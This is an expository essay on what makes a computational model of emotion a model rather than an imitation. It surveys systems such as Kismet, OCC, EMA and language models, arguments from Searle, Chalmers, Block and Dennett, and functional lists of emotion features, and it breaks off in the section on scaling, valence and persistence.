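# What makes a computational model of emotion a model of emotion and not an imitation

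## Emotion and the artificial models built of it

Computational models of emotion are programs and robots in which researchers try to reproduce some part of what emotion does in people and animals. Researchers have built them since at least the early 1990s, for various reasons. Some psychologists wanted to test a theory by running it as a program. Roboticists wanted machines that people would find easy to deal with, and designers of animated characters wanted audiences to believe in their characters. Large language models came later. Their developers trained them to predict text, and the models learned a good deal about emotion in the process. Comparing such different systems requires a description of emotion that treats its parts separately.

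### The parts of an emotional episode

Suppose a woman alone at home hears a stair creak at two in the morning. Almost at once she takes it to mean that somebody has broken in, that he might hurt her and that she could do little to stop him. Psychologists call this evaluation an appraisal. She has judged the situation by her goals, mainly staying unhurt, and by her ability to cope with it, and this judgment determines which emotion she feels. If she had been waiting up for her son, she would have felt relief at the same creak.

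Several things then change together. Her attention fixes on the staircase. Her heart speeds up, her breathing quickens and her pupils widen. She becomes ready to lock the bedroom door, reach for the phone or lie very still, and this readiness overrides whatever she was about to do. Her face and voice change. She also consciously feels afraid.

In a philosophy thesis, *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, Hamilton (2014) found that five of these parts recur across theories that otherwise disagree: appraisal, changes in brain and body, readiness to act, expression, and feeling. Valence describes how positive or negative the emotional state is as a whole, and arousal describes how activated or calm it is. Fear and boredom are both negative, but fear is high in arousal and boredom is low.

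If the intruder turns out to be the cat, the woman revises her appraisal within a second, but her heart pounds for a few more minutes, and for the next hour every noise in the house seems suspicious. By then she is in something closer to a mood, a state that changes slowly and no longer depends on the event that started it.

The parts of an emotion do not always occur together. Ortony, Clore and Collins (2022) point out in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* that people's hearts sometimes beat no faster when they are afraid and sometimes race when they are not. A modeller who cannot build everything therefore has to decide which part matters most, and theorists disagree about that.

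### Four theories of what is central

Feeling and bodily theories start from bodily changes such as a pounding heart. William James argued in the nineteenth century that an emotion is the feeling of the bodily changes that follow the perception of something exciting. On this account, the woman's fear is her sense of her racing heart and tightened breath. Someone who judged that there was a burglar downstairs without any bodily reaction would believe there was danger but not feel fear.

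Appraisal theorists treat a person's evaluation of the situation as primary. Ortony and his co-authors distinguish fear, sadness and shame by what the person takes the situation to be. Fear concerns a bad event that may happen, sadness a bad event that has happened, and shame a blameworthy act of one's own. Their plainest evidence is a World Cup final, where the same result leaves half the stadium elated and the other half devastated. They also argue against sorting emotions by bodily signs, which tend to show only when an emotion is intense. The uncomfortable warmth that accompanies rage may also accompany embarrassment, and may be missing from mild irritation. This argument concerns how to tell emotions apart, and doesn't show that an appraisal without any bodily change would still be an emotion. Appraisal theorists disagree about whether appraisal causes the emotion, is one component of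 it or is the emotion.

A third group, of whom the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, holds that people construct emotions from ingredients that are not specific to emotion. One ingredient is core affect, which *The CODA Model*, a review of theories of musical emotion, describes as a continuous bodily process that people experience as a blend of valence and arousal. Others are what a person sees and hears at the time and the concepts they have learned, including the concept "fear". *The role of language in emotion* compares the result to table salt, which has properties that neither sodium nor chlorine has. The woman in the dark house senses an unpleasant agitation and uses what she knows about burglars and fear to interpret it as being afraid. This interpretation is central to the theory, and no single ingredient is enough to produce an emotion.

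Functional theories identify an emotion by what causes it and what it changes. Cañamero (2019), in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*, sets out the psychologist Nico Frijda's list of what emotions do. They signal that an event matters to one's concerns, detect difficulty in dealing with it, and, when there is difficulty, supply new goals and shift priorities and resources. They do this for all of one's concerns in parallel. Nothing in the list refers to neurons or hormones, so a robot could in principle meet it. Cañamero accepts that, from a functional point of view, a system that does some of these things partly has emotions. She also concedes that the list gives designers very little guidance on how to build such a system.

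### Expressive faces

Some of the older machines were little more than a face. Researchers at Waseda University in Japan built one that could adjust its eyelids and the angle of its neck to the brightness of the light, apparently with little stored between the light reading and the change of expression.

Kismet, a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had much more internal processing behind its facial expressions. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes a machine one and a half times the size of an adult head, with fifteen motors to move its eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. Breazeal built it to draw people into face-to-face exchanges and, eventually, to learn from them roughly as an infant learns from a parent. The software took in images and sound, and it stored the levels of three drives (for company, for toys and for rest), the current behaviour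 and the strength of nine emotion processes. It produced a facial expression, a posture, babbling and sometimes an action.

Between input and output, hand-written detectors picked out situations such as a toy that moves too close and too fast. Each detector carried three numbers between −1250 and +1250: one for arousal, one for valence and one for stance, meaning how strongly to approach or withdraw. The threatening toy scored 1200, −1000 and −1000. Each emotion process then computed its own activation:

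activation = fit + offset + persistence − decay

Fit measured how well the three numbers matched that emotion. The offset made some emotions easier to trigger than others, and the persistence term favoured an emotion that was already active, which kept the robot from flickering between states. Decay brought the emotion back to its baseline within seconds. The process with the highest activation controlled the face. Breazeal set the threshold for showing an emotion below the threshold for acting on it, so a person who shook a toy at Kismet saw a fearful expression first and had time to stop before the robot shut its eyes and turned away.

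Two of her design problems are relevant to theories of emotion. Valence and arousal alone put anger and fear very close together, although anger typically leads to attack and fear to flight, so she added a third dimension, stance, to separate them. An early version also averaged all the influences on the robot's state, so when a tired Kismet met a threatening toy, the tiredness cancelled the alarm and no fear resulted.

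Breazeal limited her claims by putting "emotion" in quotation marks wherever she meant an analogy with animals or people. For Kismet, an emotional reaction consisted of an event, an appraisal, an expression and a tendency to act, but did not include feeling. The arousal number was only a very rough counterpart of the nervous activity that speeds up a human heart.

### Appraisal programs

The OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, began as a written theory. It takes events, people's actions and objects as inputs, and its output is a type of emotion and an intensity. It also needs a person's goals for judging events, standards for judging actions, and tastes, which determine the response to objects. The 2022 edition has twenty-four types of emotion, while the version that programmers adopted had twenty-two. Ortony and his co-authors wanted a theory exact enough to support computing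 applications, but they limited it to the representations behind each emotion and left the processes that generate emotions for others to work out.

Programmers used OCC mostly for animated characters and robots, and *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence* (Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck, 2008) called it the standard model for synthesising emotion. In the paper's example, a character receives a bunch of bananas. To produce the right emotions, the designer must have stored that the character likes bananas, that it has a goal of staying alive, that users do not normally give fruit away, and that it is on good terms with this user, so that it feels some pity that the user now has fewer bananas. Even then, the tenth banana would please the character as much as the first unless the designer added a record of past events, which OCC lacks. Storing all this is feasible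 in a small virtual world but almost hopeless in somebody's home. The paper concludes that a believable character does not need a precise model of human emotion, only a "black box" whose outputs resemble people's, whatever goes on inside.

EMA (short for "emotion and adaptation"), by contrast, was meant to explain how emotions change from moment to moment, quickly in some cases and slowly in others (Marsella and Gratch, 2009). The program takes in perceptions and the results of reasoning. It stores what Marsella and Gratch call a causal interpretation, which is a record of past events, the present state of the world and possible future actions, with a probability and a value for each outcome. Simple rules continuously rate every item in this record that matters to the agent on such variables as desirability, likelihood, expectedness, who caused it and how far the agent can control it. A pattern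 of ratings yields an emotion label. The right-hand column below applies the patterns to the woman in the dark house, a case that EMA never modelled.

| Label | Pattern in EMA | At two in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | unexpected | the creak |
| Fear | undesirable, not certain | he may come upstairs |
| Hope | desirable, not certain | the neighbours may have heard |
| Anger | undesirable, someone else's doing, at least partly controllable | he is in the hall, and she has locked the door and called the police |
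| Sadness | undesirable, certain | her mother's ring is gone |
| Joy | desirable, certain | the police have arrived |
| Guilt | bad for another, one's own doing | she has hit her son with a lamp |

The labels are mostly a convenience, used for example to choose a facial expression. The ratings determine what EMA does next, which Marsella and Gratch call coping. The program plans and acts when control is high, but when control is low it may instead alter its own stored beliefs and values, by lowering the estimated probability of the bad outcome (wishful thinking), reducing the value of a threatened goal, or dropping the goal. Any of these steps changes the causal interpretation, which the rules then rate again, and a new emotion may follow. Appraisal is always fast in this design, so when an emotion comes slowly, the delay is in the perception and reasoning that provide the input to appraisal.

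EMA calculates the fear in an agent's mood by adding up the intensities of all current items labelled "fear" and mapping the sum to a value between 0 and 1. It then adds this value to the intensity of each of those items. If an event then gives equal grounds for hope and fear, an agent with more fear than hope in its mood will respond to the fear.

Marsella and Gratch tested EMA on an accident that happened while they were filming actors in their laboratory. A pigeon flew in through the window, and within 2.6 seconds one actor had startled, backed away, raised an umbrella to hit the bird, lowered it and moved forward to help. EMA produced surprise at the noise, then fear once it had inferred an attack that it could not control. Backing away put the bird within range of the umbrella, so EMA's rating of control rose and its label changed to anger. The sequence fits the film up to this point,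 but when the bird got caught in the other actor's hair, EMA produced anger again, where the film suggests concern for the bird. Marsella and Gratch had also chosen the stored facts and the timings themselves, so the match mainly illustrates the mechanism. Their comparisons of EMA with people's own reports are better evidence. They acknowledge that EMA has no model of the body and uses mood in place of bodily processes they did not yet know how to represent.

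### Agents with moods and drives

Other researchers began with the body, or a simulation of one. In her early work Cañamero built agents that had to survive in a two-dimensional world called Gridland, among food, obstacles and enemies that could kill them. Each agent chose its actions based on the state of its surroundings and of its own simulated physiology. It stored the levels of simulated hormones and a set of survival variables that it had to keep within bounds. Some hormones excited or inhibited the whole system, and others acted only on particular receptors. An emotion was a mechanism with its own trigger, and its effects spread through the agent's behaviour and perception. Emotions usually helped the agent survive, though too much anger made it bump into things and disrupted the network it used to recognise objects.

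Her purpose was partly scientific, in that she wanted to change a parameter and see whether a given emotion still helped. She also notes that Gridland could not show how emotion might arise from processes that are not themselves emotional, because she had put each emotion in by hand and decided its function beforehand.

### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain no emotion module of this kind. A model splits text into words and pieces of words, then processes them using billions of numerical weights set during training. This produces temporary patterns of internal activity, from which the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Emotion enters through the training text. Angry people write differently from contented ones, and a system continuing a story about a woman who hears a stair creak will predict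 better if something inside it represents that she is afraid. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported finding representations of emotion concepts inside one of its models, although nobody had programmed a table of appraisals or simulated hormones into it.

The theories would rank these systems differently. A follower of James would see little value in EMA, whereas an appraisal theorist may think that EMA captures what is essential to emotion and that Kismet's facial expressions are incidental. A constructionist could point out that a language model has emotion concepts but lacks the bodily sensations that people use those concepts to interpret. The builder's purpose doesn't settle the question either, since a face made only to charm visitors might still be controlled by a mechanism that partly resembles real emotion. Which of the four kinds of system is a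 model of emotion, and by what standard?

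## Modelling an emotion, imitating one and having one

People who ask whether a program like EMA is a model of emotion sometimes want to know whether it seems emotional or has emotions itself. These are different questions, as a few simple cases show.

Suppose a psychologist writes down an equation for the woman who heard the stair creak, with probability, badness and control each running from 0 to 1:

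fear next minute = 0.8 × fear now + probability of harm × badness of harm × (1 − control)

If she locks the bedroom door and her control rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the last factor falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so each minute adds less than half as much new fear. When she sees the cat, the probability of harm drops to zero and her remaining fear shrinks by a fifth every minute, to about half after three minutes. These predictions could be false. Locking the door might make the burglar more real to her and frighten her more. But the terms of the equation stand for parts of her fear, so the psychologist can change one to predict what would change in her. That makes the equation a model of fear, possibly a bad one, though nobody would think the equation is afraid.

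A doll that cries when a child lays it on its back contains a tilt switch, a battery and a recording of a sob. It only imitates distress, and moving the switch would reveal nothing about why babies cry.

Whether something is a model depends partly on what someone uses it to represent, but interpreting something as afraid doesn't make it afraid. On most views of fear, a rabbit running from a dog is afraid, though it models nothing. Pharmacologists use frightened rats as models of human anxiety, but the rats are models only because the pharmacologists measure them and draw conclusions about people, and they would be just as frightened if nobody drew any conclusions.

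An actor playing King Lear may think about his own father's funeral until he weeps. He is then imitating Lear's grief while having grief of his own. If he hides an onion in his handkerchief instead, he only imitates, and the audience may not be able to tell the difference. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block recalls an imagined reverse case, Hilary Putnam's "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to show it.

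One system can also do two of these things at once. EMA models anger, and when programmers connect it to an animated face, it imitates anger too. The best-known argument that such a system could not also be angry compares simulating an emotion to simulating a fire or a rainstorm.

### Simulated fires and simulated grief

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, accepted weak AI, the use of computers to test theories of the mind, but rejected strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has mental states. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and the program can infer that he did not eat it. Searle imagined himself in a locked room, following English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others. With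 good enough rules, he would convince the people outside that he knew Chinese without understanding any of it. He argued that since running the program gave him no understanding, running it gives a computer none either.

Towards the end he makes a shorter argument, which applies directly to emotion:

1. A computer simulation of a fire burns nothing, and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet.
2. A computer running a program only simulates. It has the right inputs and outputs, and a program that turns one into the other.
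3. So a computer that simulates a mental state does not thereby have that state.

Searle says that this holds for pain and love exactly as it does for understanding.

Some simulations produce the real thing, even though a simulated fire, as Searle points out, burns nothing. A program that simulates a chess player can beat a real opponent. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a bill arrives at the total, and Searle accepts that his desk adding machine can calculate, although he denies that it understands numbers. We therefore can't tell from the example of fire whether a simulation of grief would produce real grief.

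The claim that a computer only simulates is harder to assess because "program" can mean two things. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012; written in 1993) distinguishes the program, which is abstract text, from the machine that runs it, in which circuits and voltages act on one another. A printout of Kismet's software does nothing, whereas running that software in the robot turned a real head away from a real toy. Searle had anticipated something like this when he pictured himself inside a robot's head, receiving symbols from its camera and sending symbols to its motors without knowing it, and insisted that he would still understand nothing. He also accepted that a running program causes things to happen, but held that, as a program, it causes only its own next step, and that water pipes and valves could produce the same steps. Both men therefore agree that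 something physical happens in the computer, but disagree about whether the right pattern of causes is enough for a mind, whatever carries the pattern.

Searle's conclusion therefore also requires his view that mental states, like fires, depend on a particular physical make-up. He compares the mind to lactation and photosynthesis, and remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce milk or sugar. He writes only that mental states are as likely as lactation to depend on their biochemistry, and he leaves open whether some other chemistry could produce them. He thinks an artificial brain with the right causal powers would have a mind, so he doesn't claim that only living things can grieve.

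Mandik's *Robot Pain* adapts the Chinese room into an argument that a robot could behave as if in pain without being in pain. Searle is awake but numbed with anaesthetic, and has memorised a program for pain behaviour. By watching where people prod him, he performs it perfectly. It doesn't seem to him that he is in pain, so he isn't, and if he can run the program without pain then so can a robot. Chalmers would reply that Searle is only carrying out the program's steps, and that any pain would belong to the whole system, just as an ant inside Searle's skull might have experiences he doesn't share. Mandik himself doubts the step from "it does not seem to him that he is in pain" to "he is not in pain". That step looks fairly safe for pain but much weaker for emotion, since people who are angry sometimes shout that they are not. Unless an emotion is simply a feeling, someone can have one without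 it seeming to him that he does, so Searle's failure to notice any grief while running a grief program would not show that there was none.

### What survives simulation

Chalmers agrees that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, and his reply to Searle explains why. He begins with what he calls causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how their connections work. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing a neuron with a silicon chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

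Most properties depend on more than a system's causal topology, the pattern of causal interaction among its parts. An aeroplane on the ground keeps its causal topology but is no longer flying. If a surgeon gradually replaced someone's digestive organs with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, they would eventually stop breaking down food. Burning requires fuel and oxygen as well as the right causal pattern. According to Chalmers, a computer with the right organisation has all of the original's organisational invariants, the properties that depend only on causal topology, and merely simulates the rest.

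He also gives an exact account of what it takes to have the right organisation. In the simplest case, a computation is a set of internal states, inputs and outputs together with rules of the form

(S, I) → (S′, O′)

which means that the system, when in state S and receiving input I, goes into state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the computation if one can match its physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones so that, for every rule, being in a state that matches S and receiving an input that matches I reliably causes a state that matches S′ and an output that matches O′. The match has to cover what would have happened as well as what did. A film of the woman on her landing passes through the same expressions as she did, in the same order, but nothing that happens in the cinema can calm the woman on the screen. The film does not implement the rule that the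 sight of a cat turns alarm into relief.

Many objects implement very simple computations. A burglar alarm with a reset button, for example, implements one with two states, calm and alarmed, in which a noise switches the system to alarmed and a second input switches it back. Chalmers accepts this, so he describes a complex system as a list of parts, each with its own states and rules, and says an object implements the computation only if it matches every part. A description with a thousand parts and ten possible states for each imposes at least 10^1000 conditions, which hardly any object will meet by accident. He thinks the relevant parts of the brain are probably neurons or something coarser, as long as the description is detailed enough to determine what causes behaviour.

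Chalmers's argument gives less support than one might expect to the idea that a program as simple as EMA has emotions. Even if every mental property is an organisational invariant, it follows only that a simulation with the brain's organisation, at the right level of detail, would have the brain's emotions. A simplified model deliberately leaves out some of that organisation, and the argument doesn't establish how much a model can leave out and still have emotions.

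His case that mental properties are invariants has two parts. The first covers the properties he calls psychological, such as learning and belief, which are defined by what a state does. If a state is a belief because of its place in a pattern of causes and effects, then anything that preserves the pattern preserves the belief. The second covers the properties he calls phenomenal, which are defined by how a state feels. For these he relies on a thought experiment set out at length in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

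Suppose that a brain and a silicon system had the same organisation but different experiences. One could turn the brain into the silicon system by replacing a few neurons at a time. Somewhere in the series, two neighbouring systems would differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. Someone could then put both versions of the differing circuit into one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience, say from red to blue, but not her organisation, so she would not remark on the change or act differently, then or later. In the case of fear, someone could turn the woman's dread off and on while she went on whispering to the police that she was terrified. Chalmers finds it absurd that experience could change so much without anyone noticing, and concludes that the two systems must have the same experiences.

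The argument is strong for anyone who, like Chalmers, thinks that noticing is a matter of what a state does. Someone who thinks noticing involves more than that can accept the odd result and say that the dread really does come and go. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, rejects the argument for a different reason. He thinks cognition is like heating, and a simulated furnace heats only a simulated house. In his view, we can imagine otherwise only because cognition is invisible to everyone except the one doing it. Harnad may well be right about why people are tempted to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't follow that the cases are alike. His furnace example needs the same extra premise as Searle's fire example.

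Emotion is an organisational invariant only if a state counts as fear because of its pattern of causes and effects, and each necessary ingredient could be replaced by something else that plays the same part. A functional theorist accepts this almost by definition. An appraisal theorist can probably accept it too, because judging a creak to be dangerous is a psychological property in Chalmers's sense. Searle, however, would object that a program that uses the word "danger" does not understand it.

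A follower of James has to decide whether fear requires an actual pounding heart or only that the brain register one. If it requires an actual one, fear is like digestion, and a simulated body isn't enough. If the brain only has to register one, a simulated heart might be enough, provided that the feeling also survives simulation. Barrett's theory gives a mixed answer. The woman's concepts and her use of them could survive simulation, but core affect is a bodily process, so it raises the same doubt as James's pounding heart.

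Chalmers makes one exception, which applies to some emotions on any of these theories. Knowledge depends partly on the outside world, so copying a person's internal organisation doesn't guarantee copying what she knows. Similarly, if the car outside belongs to a neighbour, the woman cannot be glad that the police have arrived, although she can be just as glad merely because she thinks they have.

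### The lookup table

Block's paper contains the standard argument for looking inside a machine instead of judging it only by its behaviour, even if it responds to everything as a grieving person would. Block wrote about intelligence, though, and not about emotion.

Block asks us to consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team of programmers stores those in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by deciding each time what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. The machine can continue for the whole hour, whatever the person types, but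 Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

If the first sentence tells Aunt Bertha that her sister has died, the machine will print whatever the programmers thought a grieving Bertha would type. It may ask whether her sister was in pain, lose track of the conversation, and return to an old quarrel. The only thing that has changed in the machine is its place in a list. Block points out that if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Similarly, any grief in the conversation came from a programmer who imagined it earlier.

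Block needed a device as elaborate as the lookup table because it is hard to see how anybody could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. It is much easier to see how somebody could fake an emotion without having it. Block notes that a person could behave as if in pain simply because he badly wanted to seem so, and actors routinely fake grief. The lookup table shows that the faking doesn't even require a mind at work during the performance.

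In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a much cruder program that still fooled people. It played a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it could answer, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The word "father" triggered this reply, and the mention of fear had no effect on it. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

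Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If a person had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the table would have to cover 10^60 possible sequences of remarks, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. This doesn't affect Block's conclusion that behaving in a certain way is not what makes something intelligent, but it does affect what behaviour is evidence for. Any real machine that responds well to an unlimited variety of remarks has to work out its answers somehow, because it can't have stored them all. Good behaviour over a wide range is therefore evidence of some internal processing, but not of what kind. Sloman (2004) similarly points out in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that an animal or robot that cannot compare possible plans may still, after enough training or evolution, behave like one that can, though it would have to store far more special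 cases.

Searle and Block both treat behaviour as evidence that we may have to reject once we know how a system works inside. Searle says that we would rightly credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind until we found out that a formal program explained everything it did. Block rules out much less, excluding only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored answers. He imagines Martians who behave as we do although their minds process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He admits that he can't say exactly what the richer kind of process that intelligence requires consists of.

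### Same outputs and same process

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called these two standards weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same process, taking the same steps with the same kind of stored information.

Two multiplication programs can be weakly equivalent, meaning that they always give the same answers, but work differently. Suppose one looks up 7 × 9 in a table and the other adds up nine sevens. The adding program needs roughly three times as many steps for 7 × 9 as for 7 × 3, while the lookup program needs one step for each. If children took longer as the second number grew, a psychologist would have some reason to prefer the adding program as a model of how children multiply.

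The same goes for emotion. A program could consist of a long list of situations, each with a label, such as "alone at night, stair creaks: fear", and give the same label as EMA for every situation on the list. In EMA, however, the label depends on stored beliefs, and changing one belief can alter many ratings at once. If the woman remembers that she gave her son a key, a burglar becomes less likely, she no longer has a reason to call the police, and relief becomes possible. The list doesn't include this change unless somebody has added a line for it.

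In EMA, any delay in an emotion also comes from what happens before appraisal. If that is right, someone who has already worked out what a piece of news would mean for her should react to it faster than someone who has to work it out on the spot. Psychologists could test this prediction with people, whereas a list of labels, even an accurate one, gives them no such prediction to test.

A model of emotion needs strong equivalence to explain anything, and designers of believable characters often have no use for it. Bartneck and his co-authors asked only for a "black box" with humanlike outputs, which means weak equivalence over the situations an audience would see. That is reasonable for an animated character, but the inside of such a box can't be used to predict what would happen to a person if one part of her emotion changed.

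No simplified model is strongly equivalent to a person in every detail, so a modeller has to say at what level the model's steps are supposed to match a person's. EMA is meant to match at the level of beliefs, goals and ratings, so its lack of neurons is not an objection. Researchers have since developed causal abstraction, a formal way of checking such a match.

If Block's Martians feared large predators through a process quite unlike ours, they would have fear but would be a poor model of human fear. A system can therefore have an emotion without being strongly equivalent to us.

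### Whether anything could satisfy the ordinary concept

So far the argument has relied on the assumption that "has an emotion" is clear enough to be true or false of a machine. Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, challenged the corresponding assumption about pain. He tries to answer a sceptic by designing a pain program in some detail. He grants that nobody gets wet in a simulated hurricane and that a simulation can be distinguishable from what it simulates, but the difficulty he ends up with lies in what people ordinarily believe about pain.

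People believe that pain is awful by its very nature, and that nobody can be mistaken about whether he is in pain. But some patients who have had morphine say that the pain is still there and that they no longer mind it. Either they are mistaken about their own pain or pain isn't always awful, so one of the two beliefs has to go. Dennett thinks that ordinary thought gives no principled way to choose between them. No theory of pain could respect all of our beliefs about it, so neither a computer nor a human brain could satisfy such a theory. The title of his paper, "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain", is therefore true, but not because of what computers are made of. Dennett expects that a good scientific account would give up some of the ordinary beliefs, and he sees no reason why a robot could not meet that account.

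The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another tension in the everyday idea of pain. People speak of a pain as located in a part of the body, such as a thumb, but they also treat it as an experience.

Sloman calls the ordinary concept of emotion too flawed for use in scientific questions, mainly because it lumps together motives, attitudes, moods and other states. This is a milder complaint than Dennett's, because a concept that covers too many things can be divided up. Sloman wants researchers to do so by working out which states each kind of mental architecture makes possible. But the ordinary concept also shows signs of real conflict. People say that nobody else can tell you what you feel, and they also say, "You're jealous and you don't know it." They call fear an episode that passes, and they say of a sleeping man that he has been afraid of dogs for thirty years. Somebody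 who asks whether EMA is ever afraid may be relying on several of these ideas at once, and no fact about EMA would fit all of them.

This is less of a problem for the modeller, who can specify what the model represents. A program might model how quickly people detect a threat, or how a bad mood affects the way they interpret the next piece of news. We can judge how well it does that without deciding whether everything people call fear belongs in one category.

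### Two readings of the question

Someone who asks what makes a system a model of emotion and not an imitation may thus be asking one of two things. The first is whether the system is a good model, whose parts correspond to parts of a real emotion well enough that we can learn something true about people by changing them. The second is whether the system has an emotion or only acts as if it did. Searle draws much the same distinction between weak and strong AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the weak view, a computer only simulates thought, but the simulation is still useful for studying the mind, just as simulated weather is for studying the weather.

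Whether a program is a good model of an emotion and whether it has that emotion are questions that need different evidence. A psychologist can test EMA as a model of anger by varying how much control people think they have and checking whether their anger changes as EMA's does. Even if it did in a thousand experiments, someone who shares Searle's view of emotion could still deny that EMA is angry, just as simulating rain doesn't make a computer wet. Conversely, proof that the rabbit is terrified would not make it a good model of a woman worrying about what a burglar might do to her son.

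A model has the emotion it models if emotions are organisational invariants, meaning that they depend only on how a system is organised, and if the model reproduces the relevant organisation in enough detail. Chalmers makes the same claim about minds in general. An experiment can show that the organisation matches, but not that emotions are organisational invariants. That is a philosophical claim about what emotions are, and the model's success does not support it, since a model of a storm can match the storm equally well without being a storm.

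Even if a machine had a state that functioned as an emotion does in people, whether it had an emotion would remain partly open. Megill (2014), in *Emotion, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews evidence that emotion guides what people attend to and remember, and asks whether they have to feel anything for it to do so. He concludes that a machine without feelings might in principle do the same things, and it would then have what some researchers call a functional emotion. A functional theorist would say that the machine had an emotion and a follower of James would say that it did not, even if they agreed about every measurement of it.

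## The functions a model has to preserve

The function of an emotion can mean what it does now or what it evolved to do, and these sometimes differ.

### Causal role and evolved purpose

A man finds a harmless house spider in his bath. His heart speeds up, he can't take his eyes off the spider, and he backs out of the room without showering. His fear has its usual causes and effects, so it is playing its normal causal role. But if people evolved a fear of spiders because some are venomous, his fear is failing to serve its purpose, since it isn't protecting him from anything. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is the opposite case, because its purpose is to warn people but it does nothing.

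Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, discuss a similar case from the laboratory. An experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and then gives a rat an electric shock, until the rat freezes at the tone alone. Freezing does not help the rat survive in the experiment, but Adolphs and Andler say we can still call the state fear because the same state helped rats survive in their natural environment in the past.

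They also claim that nobody can know what a state is for without knowing some of its history. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which only skin damage from the sun counts as sunburn, even though a chemical can produce exactly the same damage. In their view, a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of a person that came into existence a moment ago would have no emotions yet, although it would behave exactly like the original and claim to have them.

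The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in a comment published with the article, objects that Adolphs and Andler can't define an emotion's function both by what it does now and by its history. If scientists can identify fear's function by observing what it does now, then the duplicate has fear, because it does the same things. If only history determines the function, then those observations can't reveal it. Adolphs and Andler reply that they need both senses of function, since without some history nobody could say that an emotion had misfired.

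Scarantino's position suits a modeller better because EMA never evolved, and what a psychologist can learn from it depends on what its states do. The purpose of fear still helps us recognise the man's fear as a mistake, but a good model of him has to reproduce that mistake. A program that produced fear only in response to venomous spiders would be a worse model of him, even though it would serve the purpose of fear better than he does.

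### Two lists of features

Researchers can't ask flies or worms how they feel, so they need signs of emotion that don't depend on speech or a human face. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) propose four such signs, which they call emotion primitives: scalability, valence, persistence and generalisation. They claim that a fly may have internal states with the features that human emotions share, but not that it has fear or anger.

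Adolphs and Andler reach a longer list by imagining alien scientists with no concept of conscious experience. The aliens could explain a knee jerk by the tap that caused it. To explain more complex behaviour, they would have to assume states inside the animal that they couldn't observe directly, and one class of these states would roughly match our emotions. Adolphs and Andler leave feeling aside for practical reasons. In Scarantino's summary of their list, emotions vary in intensity, are positive or negative, involve an appraisal, and last from seconds to minutes. They also have many possible causes and effects, engage the whole organism, interrupt other activity while leaving some room for control, and can communicate something to others.

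Adolphs and Andler call the list preliminary. They drew it up from clear, ordinary examples of emotion, and they say an emotion should have most of the features but need not have all. Communication seems the easiest to do without, since the woman who lies very still in the dark isn't trying to communicate anything. Appraisal is part of how an emotion arises. The other features, slightly rearranged, give seven functions.

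### Scaling, valence and persistence

A state scales if it comes in degrees and its effects vary with the degree. Anderson and Adolphs quote Darwin on horses, whose reactions to an unexpected object run from a glance to a violent leap. The effects can change in kind as well as in size. A prey animal freezes while a predator is at a distance, which helps it avoid detection, and runs when the predator comes closer. An octopus first camouflages itself, then squirts ink and shoots away. The simplest mechanism for this is one number with two thresholds, such as "freeze above 0.3, flee above 0.7". But a harder tap on the knee also produces a bigger kick, so scaling alone doesn't distinguish an emotion from a reflex.

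As a function, valence is roughly the difference between what draws an animal towards something and what drives it away. The worm *C. elegans* approaches some smells and avoids others. Darwin thought that opposite emotions produce opposite postures, and Anderson and Adolphs find a possible case in the male fruit fly, which raises both wings to threaten a rival but holds one out horizontally and vibrates it to court a female. A number that can be positive or negative, like the one in Kismet's detectors, is enough to produce opposite responses, but a thermostat that controls both a heater and a cooler can produce them too. Opposite responses also don't always mean opposite valence, since fear widens the eyes and nostrils and disgust narrows them, though both are negative. In EMA, the pattern for surprise has no valence.

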